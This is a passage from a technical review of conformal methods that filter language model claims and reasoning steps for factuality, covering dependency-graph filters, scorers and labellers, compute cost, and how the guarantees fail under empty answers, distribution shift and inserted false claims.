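Here σ_ind is the original risk score, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues set β to 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 1. In the example, the descendants of step 2 are steps 3, 4 and 8, which have a median risk of 0.40, so the risk of step 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The risk of step 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.475, so step 2 now enters before step 3, which depends on it. The risk of step 4 rises to 0.65 because its only descendant is the wrong total. Step 8 has no descendants, so I leave its score unchanged. A threshold of 0.50 now keeps steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The real graph filter kept the same five steps. It removed the true claim that p = 8, but none of the remaining steps relied on that claim.

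### What the guarantee needs from the graph

The probability that the filtered answer is coherently factual has the same lower and upper bounds as coverage in split conformal prediction, but here the two bounds require different assumptions.

The lower bound requires only exchangeability. Even if GPT-4o drew arrows at random, annotators would still check the resulting versions of each calibration answer, and the cutoff would become strict enough to compensate. With a bad graph, the filter therefore removes more claims, but the guarantee still holds. The upper bound requires every graph to meet the two conditions, so that once an answer is wrong, it stays wrong as the threshold rises. It also requires every unfiltered answer to contain an error, although it holds approximately as long as the share of answers with errors exceeds α.

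This argument for the lower bound assumes that someone has judged the filtered versions themselves. Rubin-Toles and colleagues collected such "gold" labels for MATH, but the number of subsets to check can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Their "silver" labels need only one judgement per claim, on whether it would be true if all its ancestors in the graph were true. A filtered version then passes if every claim in it was judged "yes" and appears with all its ancestors. These labels depend on GPT-4o's graph being correct. If the graph omits the arrow from step 2 to step 3, step 3 could pass without step 2, and the lower bound would cover coherence only as the graph defines it.

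On MATH, the filter stayed within both bounds when they calibrated it on silver labels and tested it on gold ones, which suggests that the graphs were good enough. For reasoning word problems from a second dataset, FELM, they had only silver labels, and coverage was somewhat off target. When they checked graphs by hand, all ten from GPT-4o met the two conditions, compared with four of ten from the open model Llama-3.1-70B, whose graphs sometimes contained loops.

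### Results on MATH

The filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. Mohri and Hashimoto had reached 90% on MATH by removing only about a tenth of the claims, but they used a weaker standard. With descendant weighting, the filter kept at least 40% of the claims even at the strictest targets.

A simpler graph, in which each step depends on all earlier steps, kept fewer claims at most targets. It did better on FELM, where the reasoning is more linear.

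At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the claim-by-claim filter. If about 90% of outputs are error-free, only about 58% of problems end with an error-free solution that includes the answer. GPT-4 solved 72% of the problems without any error before filtering, so the filter must have removed the answer from some entirely correct solutions, which makes it a poor choice for someone who only wants the result.

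The filtered steps are more useful as a starting point for a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model the question and the surviving steps and asked it to complete the solution. They counted the new solution as an error if any of its claims or reasoning was wrong:

| Target error rate α | No filtered steps | Steps from claim-by-claim filter | Steps from graph filter |
|---|---|---|---|
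| 0.05 | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 19% | 14% |

At α = 0.05, the claim-by-claim filter barely helped, perhaps because a stricter threshold deletes more of the premises the model needs to continue. The samples are also small. On 50 problems, the size of the calibration set, the difference between 26% and 10% would be eight solutions. The conformal guarantee covers only the filtered steps, not what the model adds to them.

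Coherent answers were also easier to check. When GPT-4o judged whether filtered GPT-4 solutions contained errors, it misjudged 19% of the graph-filtered ones and 37% of the others. Most of the difference came from false alarms, some probably caused by missing steps.

The method depends on the graph, and GPT-4o struggled to draw one for longer outputs with many claims. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, since the facts of a person's life don't follow from one another. The filter can also remove far more claims outside mathematics. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the graph method to run during generation. It reports that the original method kept an average of only 17% of claims on a question-answering dataset and often returned nothing.

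### Why the graph has to be part of the calibration

A simpler method is to run an ordinary filter first and then use the graph to remove any claim that has lost an ancestor. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this, but it overshot the target.

Suppose the ordinary filter deletes step 6 of the slope problem but keeps the false step 7. The calibration counts this answer as an error and sets a stricter threshold. But the graph then removes step 7 too, because step 6 is gone, and the final answer has no false steps. Since the threshold was tightened for errors that the second stage removes anyway, a user who asks for 90% gets a higher rate and loses more claims than necessary. The two approaches kept similar numbers of claims at the same achieved rate, so the simpler one's drawback is that the rate it achieves doesn't reliably match the rate requested.

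### Learning better scores

The risk scores in this method are based on how often a claim recurs in other answers, which penalises unusual but valid reasoning. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe an entirely correct 12-step solution that used Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used in its other attempts at the problem. The filter deleted all 12 steps when it used the original scores, but kept nine when it used their learned scores.

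Replacing each yes-or-no operation in the filter with a smooth approximation lets training adjust the scores to keep as many true claims as possible. The scores combine up to 30 features, including how often a claim recurs, its position in the solution and its place in the graph. After training, the original filter uses the learned scores, so the guarantee is unaffected.

On 202 MATH problems that GPT-5-mini had solved, with α = 0.03, the learned scores raised the average number of claims kept per problem from 0.73 to 1.76, an increase of 141%. The average solution had 7.3 claims. At α = 0.02 and below, the filter rejected every claim. Since 81% of the solutions had no errors before filtering, a reader who wants 97% reliability loses about three quarters of the claims to gain 16 percentage points.

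Some of the most influential features describe the shape of the argument, such as how many later steps a claim leads to. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that these features may fail on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. A standard classifier, trained on the same features to tell true claims from false ones, kept almost no claims at strict targets, probably because a few false claims that it confidently rated as true set the threshold.

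### Keeping the opening of a trace

A filter that keeps only an unbroken run of steps from the beginning does not need a graph, because every step that a kept step could depend on is also kept. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called CROP, which gives each step a risk score and cuts the trace at the first step whose score exceeds a threshold λ. The selection rule is the same as for the straight-line graph that Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested, but the scores and intended use are different.

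The loss is 1 if the kept steps include one that annotators marked as an error, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only lengthen the kept part, so it never lowers the loss, and conformal risk control applies. CROP picks the largest λ that this method allows, which keeps the probability of a marked error in the kept part at or below α for any number of calibration traces.

The best scores came from a process reward model, a model trained to grade individual steps of a solution. At α = 0.05, CROP kept 97% of steps on arithmetic problems and 82% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A method that accepts or rejects whole traces kept 96% and 78% at the same target. Cheung and colleagues then asked four models to finish the solutions. Starting from CROP's output gave the highest accuracy in five of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where a small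 DeepSeek model reached 85% accuracy, compared with 79% using the best alternative.

The benefit depended on where the cut fell. Among traces that had originally gone wrong, cutting at or before the first error made the repair about 20 percentage points more accurate than showing the model the full trace. When the kept part included an error, so that a wrong step looked approved, accuracy was 20 points lower than when the model saw only the question.

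CROP needs no graph, so in principle it can handle long traces. But the traces from the two main datasets averaged only about seven steps, and the longest ones tended to have higher error rates and lose more steps. The guarantee allows this because it is marginal, meaning it holds on average across all traces and not for each length. The average error rate is therefore least informative for long traces, unless they have their own threshold. CROP also works only on completed traces.

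### Rewriting a step that fails

A doubtful step can also be replaced instead of deleted, as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) proposes for scientific problems. The system checks each step against the steps accepted so far and computes three weighted risks, based on rules that detect violations of physical laws, a language model's assessment, and a check that text, formulas and images agree. If the highest of the three exceeds a threshold, the system discards the step and has the model continue from the accepted steps.

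In Mo and colleagues' pseudocode, the model writes a whole solution before the checks begin and writes another after each failure, although they describe the method as real-time validation. Each problem took an average of 2.16 attempts, 16 checks and 53 seconds.

On PhyX, a benchmark of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Scientific validity, as judged by physicists, was 91.7%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 and 82.1% for DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, its accuracy was 48.9%, far below DeepSeek-R1's 71.2%. The system runs on a different model, Doubao, so the comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of the checks. The graph may not have helped, since a version with the step-by-step checks but no graph did better on PhyX in both accuracy (53.1%) and validity (92.1%).

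The claimed conformal guarantee does not cover the rewriting. Its proof repeats that of Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word and concerns choosing steps from a finished graph. It does not connect the calibrated cutoff to the threshold that triggers a rewrite. A second theorem, that all steps accepted before the first failure are correct, assumes that any step that passes the checks is correct.

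To get a valid guarantee, one would have to calibrate the whole loop by running it on calibration questions at several thresholds and counting how often the final text contains an error. A stricter threshold leads to different rewrites as well as fewer steps, so the error rate may not fall steadily, and conformal risk control would not apply directly. Learn then Test would apply, but it would require new labels for the text produced at each threshold.

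## Using other language models to score and check claims

Every filter described so far uses language models for more than writing the answer. A model that scores or labels claims is an external validator, even when it is the same model that wrote the answer, given a separate prompt. Researchers also use models to split answers into claims, draw graphs and merge the surviving claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers in systems that give the model a reference text, and used OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano for most of the other tasks.

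| Job | When it is needed | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer into claims | every answer | GPT-4 (Mohri and Hashimoto), gpt-5-nano (Chen and colleagues) |
| Scoring the claims | every answer | GPT-4 (Mohri and Hashimoto), GPT-4o (Emmenegger and colleagues), open models (Chen and colleagues) |
| Drawing the graph | every answer, if the method uses one | GPT-4o (Rubin-Toles and colleagues) |
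| Merging what is left | every filtered answer | GPT-4 (Mohri and Hashimoto), gpt-5-nano (Chen and colleagues) |
| Labelling claims as true or false | calibration and testing only | people (Mohri and Hashimoto), gpt-5-nano (Chen and colleagues), GPT-5.4 (Emmenegger and colleagues) |

Some of these jobs are avoidable. Emmenegger and colleagues ask the generator to put one fact in each sentence. They then treat each sentence as a claim, so they don't need a splitter.

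### How the scorers work

The simplest way to score a claim is to ask a model how confident it is. Mohri and Hashimoto do this in the same prompt that has GPT-4 split the text into claims, and GPT-4 gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. Their prompt reserves 1 for obvious facts, such as that the earth is round, and 0 for claims that are very obscure or hard for anyone to know, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous. The score therefore reflects a claim's obscurity as much as the model's doubt. Emmenegger and colleagues instead define 0 as objectively false. They score one claim at a time and tell the model to assume that the earlier claims are correct.

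Models tend to give round numbers as scores, so many claims tie, and a threshold can only keep or delete tied claims together. Emmenegger and colleagues break the ties by adding random noise of up to 0.01. Another option is to have the scorer reply with a single letter for true, false or "not a factual claim", and to record the probability it assigns to each letter. The score is then the share of the probability not assigned to "false".

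Frequency scoring, which gave Mohri and Hashimoto their best results, relies on the idea that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it invents:

1. The generator writes five more answers to the same question, with the randomness of its sampling turned up.
2. For each of these answers, GPT-4 receives the text and the full list of claims, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unrelated.
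3. The score counts how many of the five answers support the claim.
4. Stated confidence breaks ties, which are common because the count can take only six values.

This needs no reference text, but a misconception that the model repeats every time gets the highest score.

Entailment scoring compares the claim with a reference text, using a small model trained to decide whether one passage supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues tested three versions. Document entailment compares the claim with the whole reference at once. The other two compare it with each sentence separately but combine the results differently. The conservative version counts a claim as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. The average version takes the mean over all sentences that support or contradict the claim. If two sentences support a claim and one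 contradicts it, the conservative version rejects the claim, while the average version scores it at about two thirds (counting support as 1 and contradiction as 0). Comparing sentence by sentence can miss claims that are supported by two sentences together but by neither alone.

### How many calls one answer needs

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims. The counts below include one call for splitting and one for merging, but not the call that writes the answer.

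| Scorer | Calls for scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, given while splitting | 0 | 2 |
| Frequency across five alternative answers | 5 to write them, 5 to compare them | 12 |
| Stated confidence, one claim per call | 20 | 22 |
| Stated confidence, one claim per call, average of five samples | 100 | 102 |
| Document entailment | 20, to a small model | 22 |

Frequency scoring takes ten calls regardless of the number of claims, because each comparison covers the whole list. Scoring claims one at a time takes more calls as answers get longer. Using a graph adds one more call.

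Rubin-Toles and colleagues put their graph method at eight queries per problem, which is fewer than this count implies, so some steps must share a call or go uncounted. They estimate that a problem costs less than ten cents with GPT models and less than one cent with Llama. That is cheap for checking a finished answer, but it is a bigger obstacle for a stopping rule that has to be applied repeatedly while the model is still writing.

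### Bad scores cost content, wrong labels change the guarantee

Scorers and labellers often receive nearly the same prompt, and one model can do both jobs, but their errors have very different consequences.

A bad scorer does not break the guarantee because its mistakes show up in the calibration set. If it gives many false claims a score of 0.99, the calibration answers have higher safe thresholds (the lowest thresholds that remove every false claim), so the filter deletes more claims. The guarantee holds as long as calibration and later filtering use the same scorer.

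Emmenegger and colleagues tested their own method, which also relies on claim scores, with different ways of scoring. On biographies, they replaced stated confidence with letter probabilities. On mathematics problems answered by a smaller Llama model, they replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. In both tests, the error rate stayed within its limit and the usefulness of the answers changed only slightly.

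The guarantee does depend on the labels, because they define what counts as an error. If a model labels the calibration set, the guarantee is that this model would approve every remaining claim in at least 90% of filtered answers, which doesn't establish how often the claims are true.

The nine calibration answers in the earlier example have safe thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. For α = 20%, the filter uses the eighth, 0.75. Suppose a language model labels the claims and marks two false ones as true, those that scored 0.90 and 0.75. The next-highest false claims in those two answers scored 0.50 and 0.30, so these become their safe thresholds. The sorted list is now 0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and the eighth value is 0.60. With correct labels, the filter would use 0.60 for α = 40%, twice the error rate the user asked for.

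The damage depends on which false claims the judge misses. Suppose every answer contains exactly one false claim, its score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the calibration set is very large. With correct labels, a target of 10% gives a threshold of 0.90. Now let the judge miss 20% of the false claims:

- **Misses unrelated to the score.** A fifth of the answers look flawless and get a safe threshold of 0. The rule picks the t for which 0.2 + 0.8t = 0.9, which is 0.875. The true error rate is 12.5%.
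- **Misses among the highest-scoring false claims.** The judge now passes every false claim that scores above 0.8. The rule picks the t for which 0.2 + t = 0.9, which is 0.70. The true error rate is 30%.

In general, the true error rate is at most α plus the probability that the filtered answer contains a false claim and the judge approves it. The second case reaches this limit and is more worrying in practice, because a false claim plausible enough to get a high score may well also get the judge's approval, especially if the scorer and judge are the same model or draw on the same sources.

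Emmenegger and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the labeller information that the scorer lacks. GPT-5.4 labels claims using the person's Wikipedia article or the reference solution to the mathematics problem, while GPT-4o scores them without either. In Chen and colleagues' main comparisons, the scorer and the labeller both receive the reference text, so a misleading passage could cause errors in both the scores and the labels.

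A judge that wrongly rejects true claims leaves the guarantee intact. Its mistakes can only raise the safe thresholds, which makes the filter stricter than it needs to be. Even a low error rate can affect many answers. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will find at least one "error" in 46% of answers that contain 20 claims, all of them true.

The wording of the labelling prompt affects which mistake is more common. Chen and colleagues tell gpt-5-nano to answer "false" when a claim is ambiguous or the reference does not support it well, which errs on the side of rejecting claims. Emmenegger and colleagues define a line of a biography as true if Wikipedia supports everything in it, and as false if Wikipedia contradicts any of it. They don't specify how GPT-5.4 should label claims the article doesn't mention, and invented details are often of this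 kind.

### How reliable the judges are

Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies and compared their labels with those of gpt-5-nano. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as a person.

The three rates imply that all three labellers agreed on only about 63% of the claims. The two students outvoted the model on about 10% of claims, while the model and one student outvoted the other student on 13–14%. The model therefore compares well with these two people. But matching them is a low standard for a method that promises 90% or 95% reliability, and the result reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the judge.

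Raw agreement rates can also make raters look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each called 80% of claims true at random would agree 68% of the time. The rates also don't distinguish false claims that the model passed, which undermine the guarantee, from true claims that it rejected, which only reduce the content that is kept.

The evidence is thinner for reasoning. GPT-4o misjudged 19% or 37% of the solutions that Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it, depending on the filter. At those rates it would be a poor labeller, though newer models may do better and a labeller can usually consult a reference solution.

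These error rates also affect how to interpret earlier results. For example, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels to check their stated probabilities on medical questions, so their result shows that the method predicts those labels well.

Labelling everything by hand is often unrealistic. Emmenegger and colleagues, for example, sampled 20 biographies for each of 682 people, or 13,640 texts. But a small hand-labelled sample can correct a judge's average. Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of 5,000 filtered answers. People check a random 200 of the 5,000 and find errors in 26 (13%), while the judge found errors in 18 of the same 200 (9%). Adding the four-point gap to the judge's 8% gives an estimate of 12%.

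If the judge and the people disagreed on 12 of the 200 answers, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the hand-labelled answers alone. A better judge reduces the standard error more, but a bad judge does not bias the estimate. The correction only estimates the error rate of a filter whose threshold is already fixed. Choosing a threshold this way would require a confidence limit for each candidate threshold, as in Learn then Test.

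### Which scorers keep the most content

Any scorer preserves the guarantee, so the better scorer is the one that leaves more true claims after filtering. Chen and colleagues compared scorers on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, using open models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. They assumed perfect retrieval, so every question came with a suitable reference text.

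In a test of 16 versions of the scoring prompt, asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, particularly in mathematics. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the threshold can only be set to delete nothing, the claims marked "no", or everything. If more than a fraction α of the calibration answers contain a false claim marked "yes", the filter has to delete everything.

Averaging five responses and showing the scorer the reference text also helped consistently. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or to quote the relevant evidence made each call longer but did not reliably help.

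Larger scorers were not reliably better. Performance improved with size among the Llama models, showed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models, and got worse among the Qwen3 models. At α = 0.05, filtering with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scorer left as many answers with enough correct information to answer the question as filtering with a 32-billion-parameter one. A plausible reason is that the filter needs a scorer that rarely gives false claims very high scores, and a more knowledgeable model isn't necessarily better at this.

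On biographies, document entailment matched or beat the language model scorers, even though the entailment model has only 184 million parameters. On mathematics problems, the language models kept more true claims and returned fewer empty answers. That isn't surprising, because the reference text there was a summary of the required theorems and formulas, written by gpt-5-nano. The summary doesn't contain the steps of the solution, so the scorer has to do some calculation to check them. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that small entailment models "consistently outperform" language model scorers is therefore too strong.

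All these comparisons use gpt-5-nano's labels. If a scorer makes the same mistakes as gpt-5-nano, the false claims it keeps count as correct whenever gpt-5-nano labels them true, so small differences between scorers may not reflect differences in accuracy.

### What scoring costs in computation

Chen and colleagues say that the entailment model is over 100 times more efficient than gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but their table shows a smaller ratio. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an output of 1,000 tokens, it lists 14.4 trillion operations for gpt-oss-20b and 0.49 trillion for the entailment model, a factor of 29. For Qwen3-8B, the other language model in the comparison, the factor is 67.

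Repeated sampling could account for the difference. If the language model scores each claim five times and the entailment model only once, the factor of 29 becomes 147. Chen and colleagues averaged five samples in their other scorer comparisons, but they don't say that the figure of 100 includes this. The table's figure for entailment may also be too high, because it includes 1,000 tokens of output from the small model, and an entailment model writes no text.

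Suppose gpt-oss-20b writes an answer with 20 claims and then scores each claim five times, and each scoring call is about as long as the call that wrote the answer. Scoring then takes 100 times as much computation as writing the answer. With document entailment, scoring takes about two thirds as much computation as writing, even at the table's generous estimate. Real scoring calls may be shorter, but they would have to be very short for repeated scoring by a large model to add little computation.

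### Reasoning that is not written down

A validator can assess only what the model has written, so unwritten reasoning affects some scorers more than others. Frequency scoring and entailment need only the claim itself, so they can still assess a conclusion given without its reasoning. A scorer that checks each step against the previous ones has little to check if the model goes straight from the question to the result.

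The conformal guarantee covers only the text, so it doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. The written steps of a solution may therefore all pass the check even if the model got the result from a calculation they don't include.

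## How the factuality guarantee fails, and what it costs in content

Claim filters can meet the factuality guarantee while leaving answers with almost no content, and the guarantee can stop holding if something changes after calibration.

### An empty answer counts as correct

An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter can meet any target without checking the claims. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, about 25% of GPT-4's biographies had no errors before filtering. If a program deleted 87% of the biographies at random and left the rest unchanged, about 90% of its outputs would count as correct, because 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25 ≈ 0.90. But about three in four of the remaining biographies would contain an error.

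Real filters use scores and do much better than this, but empty answers still inflate their success rates. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* separates the two contributions:

P(no false claim) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(no false claim, given not empty).

In the earlier test of GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, where only 17% of answers were non-empty at a target of 95%, the retrieved evidence fully supported 89% of the non-empty answers. Empty answers count as successes, so the success rate was about 98%, with 83 points from empty answers and only 15 from non-empty ones. Without the filter, 65% of answers were fully supported. The filter raised that share to 89% among the answers readers see, but it cut the share of questions with a fully supported answer to 15%.

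The 89% doesn't violate the guarantee, even though it is below the 95% target, because the guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions. If only 17% of answers are non-empty, an overall error rate of 5% allows up to 29% of the non-empty ones to contain a false claim (0.05/0.17). Someone who reads only non-empty answers might easily assume the 95% applies to those answers.

### Measuring what is left

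Chen and colleagues introduced four measures that show this loss. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is true. Sufficient correctness is the share of all answers that contain enough correct information to work out the right response, as judged by gpt-5-nano with the reference text. Conditional sufficient correctness is the share of answers with enough information before filtering that still have enough afterward.

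Here are ten invented answers after filtering:

| Number of answers | What the filter left | Enough information before? | Enough information after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | only true claims | yes | yes |
| 1 | only true claims | yes | no |
| 1 | only true claims | no | no |
| 1 | a false claim | no | no |
| 3 | nothing | yes | no |
| 1 | nothing | no | no |

Nine of the ten answers contain no false claim, so the filter achieves 90% factuality. The non-empty rate is 6/10, and factuality among the non-empty answers is 5/6, or 83%. Sufficient correctness is only 3/10, partly because the generator left necessary information out of three answers before filtering. Conditional sufficient correctness excludes those three and is 3/7, or 43%, so the filter made four of the seven usable answers unusable.

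None of these measures can replace the factuality rate. A filter that deletes nothing scores 100% on both the non-empty rate and conditional sufficient correctness.

Chen and colleagues report that the conditional measure always matched or exceeded the unconditional one, because it divides the same count by a smaller or equal number. The gap was wider for mathematics and search questions than for biographies, which suggests that the generator more often failed to provide enough information for those questions. A filter can't supply the missing information, but a better reference text can. With references, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote sufficiently correct biographies of little-known people about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

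### What a stricter target costs

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much content survives at targets from 80% to 95%. In their simplest test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60 questions from the HotpotQA dataset after a single search for documents. They split the answers 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The last column multiplies the two before it:

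| Target | Non-empty answers | Fully supported, among non-empty | Questions with a fully supported, non-empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 77% | 62% |
| 95% | 21% | 89% | 19% |

Raising the target removed faulty answers to about 17% of the questions, but also good answers to about 44%. The loss of good answers was similar when the model could run up to three searches, each building on the last. Across three datasets and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini), filtering at a 95% target left 10% to 51% of answers non-empty and kept 4% to 31% of claims.

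Two features of the experiment probably make these losses worse than necessary. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, so a single high-scoring false claim sets the threshold for every new answer. The scores are also crude. They multiply a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and a claim with the wrong date can be almost as similar to the document as one with the right date. But better scorers don't remove the problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, every type of scorer kept few true claims at the higher targets.

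### How a 90% average can hide a topic at 70%

Suppose 80% of the questions a system receives are about films and 20% are about drug interactions. After filtering, 95% of the answers about films and 70% of the answers about drug interactions contain no false claims. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though three in ten answers about drug interactions contain a false claim.

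Because the success rate differs between topics, the average also depends on the mix of questions. If drug questions grow to half of the total, the overall success rate falls to 82.5%, even though the model, the filter and the success rate within each topic are unchanged. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the success rate for one domain or user may be far from the target, and that a drastic change in the inputs may void the guarantee.

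The size of the change in the questions limits how far the error rate can rise. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to email classifiers, bounds the error rate by α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In this example ε is 0.3, because the share of drug questions rose by 30 points, so the bound is 40%. The actual error rate is 17.5%. In practice nobody knows ε, so the bound mainly shows that small changes do little harm.

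Separate thresholds for the two topics would keep the average at 90% for any mix of them. Cherian and colleagues interpret their group guarantees as protection against any shift that only reweights the chosen groups. This protection does not cover a third topic outside those groups.

### Weighting the calibration examples

If the new mix of questions is known, one can reweight the old calibration set to match it. With 80 film answers and 20 drug answers in the set, and an even mix in use, each film answer gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each drug answer a weight of 50/20 = 2.5. The threshold is then the lowest value at which the answers whose safe thresholds lie at or below it hold 90% of the total weight. (The total includes the new answer, whose safe threshold counts as infinite because nobody knows it.)

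This restores the 90% average for the new mix, but the two topics can still have different rates. The threshold also becomes less precise. The usual measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 100 to 64, and it would fall to 20 if all new questions were about drugs.

The topic shares of real prompts are unknown, so the weights have to be estimated. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn each prompt into an embedding and train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. A calibration prompt that looks like a new one gets a high weight. The method needs a batch of new prompts but no labels for them.

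Lin and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% target, standard conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for each of the 16 open models, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where coverage had been worst, but it made the answer sets somewhat larger. Its guarantee is also weaker than the standard one, because coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave on old and new prompts. Measuring that difference requires labels for the new prompts.

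In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply weighting to claim filters and update the weights as new prompts arrive, again without new labels. They prove that the average error rate over time approaches the target as the numbers of prompts and calibration examples grow. Because this result covers only the average, the error rate can exceed the target in some weeks if it is below the target in others.

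Their proof assumes that the correctness of the claims, given the prompt and the answer, has the same distribution as before. This is plausible when people start asking about other topics, but it fails when the facts change, such as when a country elects a new president. The proof also assumes a limit on how much more common any kind of prompt and answer can become, so it doesn't cover kinds that could never have appeared in the calibration set.

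### Calibrating on one model and filtering another

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration claims come from a different model. They set thresholds with 50 GPT-4-written examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's study and applied those thresholds to answers from three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 questions answered by the model under test. The test data came from FActScore, about 1,000 MATH problems and 1,000 Natural Questions.

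With the GPT-4 examples, factuality often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment scorers seemed robust to the change with Qwen3-4B, but they kept far fewer true claims, and their advantage disappeared with Llama-3.2-3B.

The labeller changed as well as the model that wrote the claims. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano labelled the test claims, under a prompt that errs towards rejecting them. A stricter judge lowers the measured factuality even if the claims are equally good, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the change of model. The distinction may not matter much to a user, since either change makes the conditions of use differ from those of calibration.

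Cheung and colleagues found a similar failure with CROP, their method for keeping the opening steps of a solution. They trained the step scorer and set the threshold on arithmetic problems, with a target error rate of 5%, then applied both to the word problems of GSM8K, where 14.8% of the kept openings contained an error. When they trained and set the threshold on GSM8K and tested on arithmetic, the rate was 5.1%, close to the target, though no guarantee covered that result either. Errors may be easier to recognise in arithmetic, which would make a threshold set there too lenient for word problems.

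Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new setting restores the full guarantee, but Cheung and colleagues point out that a new task, prompt distribution, generator, scorer or labelling policy can make recalibration necessary again. Until someone has collected and labelled the new examples, the system runs without a valid guarantee.

Small samples can also give poor thresholds. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took models that choose among fixed options and can decline to answer, trained them on new tasks, and set a threshold for each task from 160 labelled examples, with a target error rate of 10%. On financial news, the smaller model answered only about 5 of 400 test inputs and got 2 wrong. The larger one answered about 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. These counts are too small to estimate the true error rates well, but they show that a formally certified threshold can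 let very few answers through.

### Plausible false claims

An answer can also contain a kind of error that was rare or absent in the calibration data. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues had gpt-5-nano rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer as false ones, and left the calibration data unaltered. They kept a false claim only if the model rated it as an error it could have made itself. The scorers were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

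On all three datasets, factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. In mathematics it dropped quickly even when only 10% of claims were false, perhaps because changing one number can make a step wrong. Very strict targets brought factuality back up, but only by deleting most of the true claims as well.

We should expect a steep fall when a single false claim spoils an answer. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, all true, and the filter catches each inserted falsehood with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. At an insertion rate of 10%, the filter has to catch two falsehoods, and the answer comes out free of falsehoods 64% of the time. That falls to 33% at a rate of 25%, where it has to catch five, and to 11% at a rate of 50%. Even the mildest version of the test changes nearly every answer, so it is a severe stress test, not a forecast of ordinary use.

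Chen and colleagues then put false claims into the calibration set too, while keeping the share in the test set at 25%. With 10% in the calibration set, factuality remained far below the target. With 25%, matching the test set, it reached the target, and with 50%, the filter became stricter than necessary.

However, matching the shares left many more answers empty, most of all in mathematics. Convincing false claims probably score nearly as high as true ones, which raises the threshold until few true claims can pass. This remedy also requires knowing roughly how many false claims to expect and what they will look like. False claims that are more common or more convincing than expected would still get through.

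### When the score changes but the question does not

Models that work together often read each other's answers, which can change their scores for the same question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. The resulting answer sets contained the right option 90% of the time. When the models saw other agents agree on a wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. It rose above the target when the other agents were right or divided.

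When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, its overall coverage under pressure was 76%. Coverage was again much lower among the questions where the predictor had been unsure but had usually still included the right option, falling from 87% to 47%.

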